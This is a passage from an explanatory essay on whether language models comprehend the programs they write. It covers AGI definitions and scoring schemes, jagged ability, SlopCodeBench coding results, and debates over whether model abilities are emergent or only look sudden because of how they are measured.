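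Naur's three abilities are all observable. Researchers could have a model build an app from a vague request and then, in a new session with only the code, ask the model why the app treats a missed day as it does. They could change the app's purpose, for instance from tracking personal habits to helping a physiotherapist monitor patients, and see whether the model recognises that losing a streak might now discourage patients from reporting honestly. Programmers who had written similar apps, and others who had only read the code, could do the same tasks for comparison. The cases would have to be unusual enough that the common convention gave the wrong answer, as in the studies that swapped symbols.

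Good results would rule out specific alternatives to comprehension. Arithmetic has already ruled out a complete table, and success with swapped symbols rules out reliance on their ordinary meanings. Consistent success with new purposes would be hard to explain as the recombination of fragments, unless the recombination kept track of what the fragments were for. Mousavi (2026), in *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?*, goes further and uses "understanding" to mean outputs that agree with a correct account of what is being understood. On charts showing the messages that parts of a system exchange, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.6 got about 88% right on the basic order of events, but only about 36% when they had to simplify or combine charts.

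Bad results are harder to interpret, because a system can fail for reasons other than a lack of comprehension. Mousavi's models succeeded at the harder reasoning in only a few cases, by writing and running a Python program. A test that forbids this may measure how well a model keeps track of many routine steps, while a test that allows it measures the model together with its tools.

Behaviour can't settle the argument with Searle. A model that explained, justified and modified its programs as well as the best human programmers would meet Naur's standard, but Searle would still say that it was only following rules for manipulating symbols. Anyone who agrees with him needs evidence of a system's comprehension other than its behaviour.

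## General ability, narrow ability and systems that are capable but dumb

A chess engine can beat every living grandmaster, yet hardly anyone feels obliged to say that it understands chess, partly because it can't do anything else. A language model can't be dismissed as narrow in this way if it writes habit trackers, explains tax forms and proves theorems. Some people conclude from this range that the models are generally intelligent. Others reply that a system can be very capable and still dumb.

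A narrow system is competent at one kind of task and cannot carry that competence over to others. General intelligence is competence across very many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, though authors disagree about how many kinds and how much competence it requires. A system has jagged ability when its strength at one task does not predict strength at tasks that people find similar or easier. People cannot tell from a jagged system's successes where it will fail, as they can with a narrow system, which fails at everything outside its field.

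### Breadth, level and reliability

Claims about general ability often conflate breadth, level and reliability. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do. Level is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Reliability is how often it reaches that level when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly.

A single score can fail to show whether a model lacks breadth or reliability. Suppose two models each deliver the right app for 90 of 100 requests. The first lacks breadth, so it always succeeds on the same 90 and always fails on the other ten. The second lacks reliability and has a 90% chance of success on every request. If each model retries its failures once, the first still has 90 right and the second should have about 99. Retrying helps only if somebody notices the failure, and a user who never reads the code may not.

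Four very different cases fall roughly here:

| Case | Breadth | Level | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Above every human player | Very high |
| Natural selection | Every organ of every living thing, but only things that reproduce | Often beyond human engineers | Very low per attempt, since few mutations help |
| Human programmer | Wide, including jobs learned from scratch | High in a few fields, ordinary in most | Fairly high on familiar work |
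| Current language model | Very wide wherever text or code will do | From expert to poor | Uneven, and hard to predict |

Natural selection is the odd one out, because it has both breadth and a high level and still almost nobody calls it intelligent.

### Competence without comprehension

Eyes show how natural selection produces such results. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark. If the patch lies in a shallow pit, the animal can also tell where the light comes from, and a deeper pit with a narrower opening gives a rough image. Clear tissue over the opening can then thicken into a lens. Each stage spread because it helped the animals that had it, and none of them existed for the sake of a later one.

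Natural selection's lack of foresight left a flaw in the eyes of people and other vertebrates. Nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which makes a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have their fibres behind the retina and no blind spot. An engineer who noticed the fault would start again, but natural selection can't easily pass through a stage at which the animal sees worse.

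Daniel Dennett called this sort of achievement "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he paired Darwin, who showed that a process with no understanding could design organisms, with Turing, who showed that a machine could do perfect arithmetic without knowing what a number is. He also compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks rather like it, though termites have no plan as Gaudí did. Dennett thought that comprehension consists of many smaller competences and comes in degrees, and that people usually get the order backwards by assuming that competence comes from comprehension.

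This is a good answer to anyone who infers comprehension directly from a working program, but it doesn't show that language models lack comprehension. Natural selection has no comprehension, yet it produced programmers who have it, and training could likewise produce a model that has it. If Dennett is right that comprehension comes in degrees, "capable but dumb" is also too crude a label for a model that can explain what a streak is for but doesn't foresee that sick users will lose theirs.

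In a February 2024 statement that Willison reproduced, François Chollet called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that works by memorisation and interpolation, meaning filling in between known examples. He wrote that such a curve can be very useful for automating a known task that resembles its training data. In his view, a system doesn't need intelligence to be useful across known, fixed situations, and memorisation works as long as the system doesn't have to adapt to anything new.

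The part about usefulness still holds, as any chess engine shows. The part about how the models work has held up less well. As late as May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* catalogued how those two models failed at unfamiliar games, but by September GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the games in its better harness. Chollet may have been right about the models of early 2024, which their developers had not yet trained to reason at length. But applying his description to the newer models means counting working out the rules of an unseen game as interpolation, and then the word no longer distinguishes models from people.

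### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a grid. They chose to classify systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work. One axis is breadth, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance level, for which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the thresholds. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

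Chess is easy to place on the grid. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid's examples, which list Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo under "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same grid but rates AlphaGo as superhuman, so even the easy cases leave some room for judgment.

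Language models are harder to place. A general system has to meet the threshold on most tasks, so a model with uneven abilities can get a low rating. Read literally, the rule makes a model Emerging if it reaches the 99th percentile on 45 of 100 tasks and the 30th on the other 55, while a model that reaches the 51st percentile on 60 tasks and can't do the rest is Competent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, reports that the grid rated models from about 2024 no higher than "Emerging AGI". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses Competent as its bar for AGI and describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

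Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" are too few values for breadth. A model that writes code, essays and proofs but can't follow a tune must be classed as one or the other. They propose five grades, based on how many kinds of task a system masters and how varied these are. The grid also has no separate measure of reliability, which may matter most to someone who depends on a program.

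### A score from ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and using statistics to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They drew ten abilities from the rest and gave each a tenth of the total score.

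| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
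| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but no official scores have replaced theirs. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still relies on the 2025 scores. Progress on unfamiliar puzzles would add little to the total, because it counts under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points. Perfect reasoning would have raised its total only to 60. Most of its missing points were in memory, vision and speed.

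Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, and Laura Hiscott argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that this puts AI about halfway to AGI, and that ordinary research and engineering will cover most of the rest. Khoja later became more confident in his forecast there, which gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. "Halfway" assumes that the remaining points are about as hard to gain as the earlier ones. One reason to doubt this is that the score for storing memories stayed at zero between 2023 and 2025.

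Critics have mostly objected to adding up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories would still get nine points for its speed, and asks whether anything that forgets every session could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that averaging lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of averaging them, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also warn about workarounds, such as fitting an entire project into the prompt, which makes up for the lack of lasting memory only until the work goes on for days or weeks.

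A deeper difficulty, which olympiad medals also raise, is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question and guessed at the others. A person with that score could probably also plan a holiday, but the program could only answer test questions. Testing ten abilities is much more reliable than testing one, but the problem remains because each ability's score still comes from a sample of tasks.

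In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly presented Google DeepMind's own list, also of ten abilities, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. It leaves out mathematics and general knowledge but includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which means knowledge of one's own thinking. Metacognition matters for vague requests because a model that can't distinguish a safe guess from a doubtful one has no basis for deciding when to ask about streaks. Burnell and Kelly want to compare models with a representative sample of adults, whereas Morris and colleagues compare them with skilled adults and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult. The same model could therefore count as generally intelligent by one standard but not by another.

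### Whether program writing is a narrow skill

Programming is on neither list. Hendrycks and colleagues left out specialised know-how because they wanted to measure the underlying abilities. But programming is an unusual specialism, because a program can be about anything. Writing a habit tracker requires some understanding of why people give up on habits, and writing a pharmacy app requires knowing which medicines conflict. Anyone who could write a suitable program for every request would need to know something about nearly everything and be able to learn the rest.

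Real requests, however, come from a much smaller range, since many people ask for to-do list apps and few ask for anything without a precedent. A programmer can also write a good program for a task they do badly. Chess engines, for example, beat the people who wrote them.

Sweigart, in *Vibe Coding Experiment Failures*, describes asking three models from 2025 for small apps while pretending he couldn't program. They easily produced programs that draw rectangular mazes. When he asked for a circular maze, they scattered walls at random and left parts of it unreachable. When he asked for pinball, they kept producing something like Pong, the old tennis game, even after he told them not to. None of their family tree editors could draw a second person, although years earlier GPT-4 had worked out the format of Daniel Jackson's family records from one entry. People would expect anyone who can decipher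 a family tree file to be able to draw two boxes with a line between them.

These trials come from one programmer, who used a basic drawing library and gave no count of attempts. Newer models that can look at the finished app would probably do better. Still, the trials suggest that writing programs isn't a single skill. A model writes good programs where the rest of its knowledge is good and where similar programs are common. Program writing is therefore far too broad to fit the definition of a narrow system, but one good habit tracker is weak evidence that the model will handle the next request well.

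### SlopCodeBench

The next request is often a change to the same program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality output.) It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent gets a new specification and has to extend its earlier code, with no record of the earlier conversation. One problem starts as a tool for searching Python files. The next specification adds two more programming languages, and later ones add searching by the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and then three further languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

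The specifications are detailed, down to the names of the fields in the output, so they are not vague in the way that a one-line request is. But the agents never see the tests and have to work out unstated edge cases for themselves. There are three measures of success:

- The core rate counts checkpoints at which the program passes the tests of what the specification explicitly mentions or shows.
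- The isolated rate requires it to pass every test for the new checkpoint, including hidden ones for unusual inputs and errors.
- The strict rate also requires everything from earlier checkpoints to work.

By 21 November 2026, the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* showed these results for some of the leading models, each in its best listed run by the isolated rate:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint |
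|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | $7.91 |

The best strict rate is 32 checkpoints out of 196, three more than GPT-5.5 passed. These differences are small. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at a higher effort setting that cost four times as much. The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, are not on the list, but the lack of improvement up to Astra is striking given how fast scores rose on Vibe Code Bench and ARC-AGI-3 in the same year.

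Much of the gap between 70% and 16% arises because the strict result requires a program to pass every test. If a checkpoint had 40 tests and a program had an independent 97% chance of passing each, it would pass them all only $0.97^{40}$, or 30%, of the time. A mistake that the agent never repairs also makes it fail the strict measure at every later checkpoint. The models therefore usually get the main behaviour right but seldom get everything right. On the scales above, they fall short mainly in reliability.

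Orlanski and colleagues think the agents also make things harder for themselves by letting their code decay. They give each function a mass, which grows with the number of separate paths through it, $CC$, and its number of lines, $SLOC$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to its main function, which grew from 13 paths and 38 lines to 92 paths and 240 lines, increasing its mass about 18-fold. The model wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options, where most programmers would have written one helper function and called it seven times.

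Erosion averaged 0.68 across all the agents' runs, compared with 0.34 in 473 public Python projects written by people. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. The comparison is a little unfair because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a human programmer's saved change may be tiny. Well-kept public projects also don't represent what people write in a hurry.

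The evidence that the mess causes the failures is also weaker than one would expect. The correlation between a program's erosion and whether it passed the next checkpoint was almost zero (−0.018). With instructions to avoid slop, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Peter Naur's compiler took years to decay, so untidy code may cause failures later than the eighth checkpoint, where the longest problems end.

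### Jagged ability in models and in people

Melanie Mitchell, who has called for better tests of machine cognition, gives the fullest account of jaggedness in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. Models do extremely well and then fail, often unexpectedly. She asks how a system can beat people at advanced mathematics but fail at a problem for schoolchildren, or answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone rewords it. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in models.

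One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. A solver that has learned to use every number in a problem will subtract the five and get 185. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when problems included such details. Mitchell attributes failures like this to models learning from text rather than exploring the world as people do, a contrast that Gopnik also draws.

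One reply is that people are uneven too. A brilliant programmer may be hopeless at guessing what users want, and nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their head. Irrelevant or misleading details also lead people to make mistakes. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many university students say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. We don't find any of this jagged because we judge which tasks are similar by what people find similar. If we grouped tasks by how language models perform on them, human ability might look jagged, because people can catch a ball but can't recite a page they have just read.

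This reply explains why the models' profile looks strange, but not why rewording a question should change the answer. Rewording changes people's answers too, though usually less. There is also evidence against Mitchell's contrast as she puts it. When psychologists say that one skill predicts another, they mean that people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a variety of abilities rose in close step with pre-training computation, which implies that models good at one thing also tend to be good at others.

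Only the practical part of her contrast remains. A customer who sees that a programmer has made a neat, working list of habits can fairly assume that the streaks won't vanish at New Year, because programmers who make neat lists are mostly careful. The customer has much less reason to assume this of a model, even a very good one. Jagged ability is a problem because it makes the shortcuts people use to decide whom to trust less reliable.

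### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by setting a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" and offer their definition partly to give the term a fixed meaning.

Some sceptics have changed their minds about what counts as intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice, in March 2025 and March 2026, as models got better at the old ones.

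Some of these changes are fair. Hofstadter had predicted that only a general intelligence could play top-level chess, and Deep Blue's play proved him wrong. If he had kept insisting on it, he would have had to credit Deep Blue with abilities it plainly lacked. Chollet has kept the same definition of intelligence since 2019, and it is sensible to replace a test that developers can train for. But because the test changes, it is fair to ask him, before the next model arrives, which result would satisfy him.

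Some accusations of moving the goalposts can be settled by checking dates. Searle and Block published their objections to judging by behaviour in 1980 and 1981, more than forty years before GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test, so they did not invent those objections to dismiss its result. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed that real human-level AI would mean machines able to do most of the work people are paid for. That standard predates today's language models, and no model has met it. By contrast, a critic has moved the goalposts if they relied on the models' trouble with novelty in early 2026 and quietly switched to some other failing after Astra's results.

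Enthusiasts have also changed the criteria for AGI, usually making them easier to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered counting an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The *Nature* article that declared the matter settled in February 2026 used a less demanding definition than the older one.

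Predicted dates for machines matching human workers have also slipped. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. Even the later date, January 2027, looks optimistic given a strict rate of 16% on SlopCodeBench, though nobody has tested a group of software engineers on the same problems.

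### Capable systems that matter anyway

A system doesn't have to be intelligent to matter. Natural selection involves no planning, yet it has produced antibiotic-resistant bacteria that kill people.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies this thought to policy. It argues that governments should ignore the question of whether a system has reached AGI and watch for three dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and AI research without human help. A model with any of these could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because, for example, it can't fold clothes. Seven months later Hendrycks published a definition of AGI, a term he had called not very useful. The two positions are compatible, since one can want a precise measure of generality without wanting laws to wait for it.

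The argument is convincing for abilities that somebody has already thought of. Generality matters for abilities nobody has thought of, because a narrow system can surprise people only within its field. Nobody needs to check whether a chess engine can write malicious software, for example. With a model that turns almost any description into a program, anything people might ask for is worth checking.

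## What calling an ability emergent does and does not explain

Nobody can test a model on everything people might ask for, so it would help to know in advance which abilities a larger model will have. When an ability turns up that nobody foresaw, researchers often call it "emergent". The word has at least four meanings:

- Developers did not explicitly train the model for the ability.
- Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
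- The ability appears suddenly as models grow, with little sign of it beforehand.
- A simpler, higher-level theory describes how the model does the task, so that nobody has to follow every parameter.

*What Would the Chatbot Say?*, in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example of the first meaning. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes pictures as lines and shapes. The model wrote code for a crude but recognisable unicorn. The crudeness delighted Bubeck, who took it as a sign that the model hadn't copied the picture from the internet.

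Program writing as a whole is no longer emergent in this sense. Jason Wei, who did most to popularise the term, writes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that one reason such abilities are interesting is that the trainer specifies only next-word prediction. But developers now choose training text that is largely code, add pairs of requests and programs, and reward programs that pass tests. Particular feats may still be emergent. For example, presumably nobody trained GPT-4 to decipher the Jackson family's private file format. Developers rarely publish their training data, though, so outsiders can seldom tell how closely a feat resembles something in it.

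### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergence in the second sense. They collected published results for five families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted each family's scores against the computation used in training. Most of the tests included a few worked examples in the prompt. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose well above it. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion.

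When a language model fails at a task, a larger model of similar design may still succeed. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the major design changes they had suggested.

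The size at which an ability appears varies between models, because other factors matter too. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data, including more code, may be part of the reason.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists specialised coding tasks among the examples of emergence. Program writing meets the second definition, but so does almost everything else a model can do, because a small enough network can't even spell. Wei and colleagues concluded from the definition that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. That doesn't follow if the smaller models are improving in ways the score doesn't measure.

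### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Suppose a habit tracker needs ten steps, such as creating the database table, saving a tick and reading it back after a restart, and works only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it produces a working app about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$).

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right, on average | All ten steps right |
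|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Someone who tried the first model on 100 requests would probably see no working apps and conclude that it lacked the ability. The last model would then seem to have gained the ability suddenly, even though the average number of correct steps rose only from five to nearly ten.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. In their simplified model, a network with $N$ parameters gets a single token right with probability $p(N)$, and a task requires $L$ correct tokens:

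$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one, so $p$ rises smoothly towards 1 as the network grows. The accuracy seems to rise more abruptly when the answer is longer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored. It used four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Scores jumped as the models got larger when only a perfect answer earned credit. The same answers showed steady improvement with size when they were scored by how many tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct them. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, more often than expected by chance.

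The same reasoning applies to three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, these scores correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. From the second model to the third, size grew about thirteenfold and the score grew tenfold, but accuracy per digit only about doubled. This is a rough check, because real models don't work digit by digit, but it shows no sign of a jump in accuracy per digit.

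Schaeffer and his co-authors also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on it appeared under two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest, so a model that goes from 5% to 45% confidence in the right answer gets no credit if it still prefers a wrong one. Finally, they produced a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to classify handwritten characters, and larger networks did steadily better. The jump appeared when they counted a success only if a network classified every character in a set correctly.

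"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" doesn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones come from the researcher's choice of measure. Colin Raffel, who co-wrote "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" with Jason Wei, accepts that partial progress may come before a correct answer. He replies in Communications of the ACM that models can still suddenly become able to do a task "under the natural definition of performing the task". He is right as far as users are concerned, because a partly correct habit tracker is of little use to them. For forecasting what the next model can do, a measure that gives credit for partial progress is better.

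The best system on Vibe Code Bench passed 62% of workflows in March 2026 and 94% in November. If a user needs ten workflows to succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of a fully working app rose from under 1% to over 50%. The under-1% figure is probably too low, because the failures clustered in the hardest applications. Even so, an improvement of about half in the published score could easily feel like a new ability to the user.

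A harness can produce a similar effect without changing the model. If a model gets 90% of steps right and the harness helps it find and fix half of its mistakes, 95% of steps end up right, and the success rate over ten steps rises from 35% to 60%.

None of this explains why accuracy on each step improves. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, based on many researchers' observations, that the average error per token falls smoothly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why the intermediate steps get better. A falling average also doesn't show which steps will improve. A model could get better at predicting text on average by learning more surnames, while still handling dates at New Year as badly as before.

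### Jumps that a finer measure does not remove

Some jumps remain when researchers measure more finely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examined models at many points during training and recorded the probability each gave to the correct answers on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Even on this continuous measure, performance hardly improved until the model's average prediction error on its training text fell below a certain level. The paper proposes defining an emergent ability by this level of error instead of by model size. The finding is evidence that scoring does not explain every jump, though a bend in a curve is much less sudden than an ability appearing from nowhere.

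Some tasks also require a minimum number of components. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't solve unless it has enough layers. The blog post *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* makes the same point with a circuit that adds one to any number from 0 to 254, which needs some minimum number of logic gates to work for every number. Slightly fewer gates would still be enough for half the numbers, so whether the ability is sudden again depends on whether partial success counts.

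Hard minimums of this kind probably matter less for a programming agent than for a network that must answer at once, because the agent can write out intermediate steps or run code, spreading a long computation over many tokens.

### Forecasting an ability before training

An ability isn't emergent in the third sense if researchers can predict it from smaller models. They had an early success with program writing. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval's short programming problems from models that used a thousandth of the computation. Some individual problems did not follow the trend.

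Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that a simple formula described the share of problems solved, $Q$, in terms of the computation used in training, $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The constants $A$ and $\alpha$, both positive here, differ from one benchmark to another. Solving for $Q$ gives $\exp(-A/C^{\alpha})$, a curve with the same shape as the one in Schaeffer's simplified model, but with computation in place of parameters. After being fitted to the runs that used less computation, the formula predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.5 on LBPP, another set of Python problems.

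That is impressive, but they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has begun to show, but not when it will first appear.

Other abilities are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up, and one test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments but a clean one in another's. Krajewski and colleagues kept their set-up much more uniform, which may partly explain why they did better.

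A more recent method measures models' progress on the individual steps of a solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read expert solutions and recorded how highly each model rated the expert's next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may already favour the crucial steps when it sees the solution up to that point. The researchers used these ratings to rank 18 models on programming olympiad problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the models' actual ranking, they reached 0.78, compared with 0.25 for a ranking by average error on general text. In a separate test, they forecast accuracy later in a training run, after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

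This supports Schaeffer's view that partial progress is often there if you look for it. But it requires someone to have thought of the task and supplied solutions, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has imagined. The most recent of these studies, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), accepts that better measures remove some but not all of the irregularity. It relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same average error have much the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be.

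These forecasts are also harder to apply to the models that now build apps. Most of the forecasts start from the amount of computation used in pre-training, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as reinforcement learning on programming tasks, can change performance substantially without adding to that amount. The programming problems in these studies are also short and precisely stated. How well a model writes short functions is fairly predictable, and so not emergent in the third sense, but these studies give no forecast of when a model will start to handle a vague request for a whole application well.

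### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and his co-authors think this dispute rests on the wrong definition of emergence. They argue that in physics and biology, a property is emergent when a new and more compact description of a system predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without knowing where any molecule is.

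They list five conditions and expect emergence to meet at least some of them:

- Scaling: adding components produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
- Compression: the system forms compact internal representations and uses them.
- Novel bases: it discovers a small "alphabet" of elements that it combines to represent many things.
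- Generalisation: what it gains from one task helps it with different ones.

Under this definition, a jump in scores is not enough to make an ability emergent. They point out that a program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, and then suddenly work, but nobody would call that emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems such as crystals, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models are the second kind, since they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a model, Krakauer and colleagues would probably not call it emergent. This is a stronger objection to calling program writing emergent than it is for most abilities, because developers train models so directly to write programs. But the objection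 isn't decisive, because their own examples of emergence include flocking birds and cells in the visual system, which evolution or learning also shaped.

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the model. Their best candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves.

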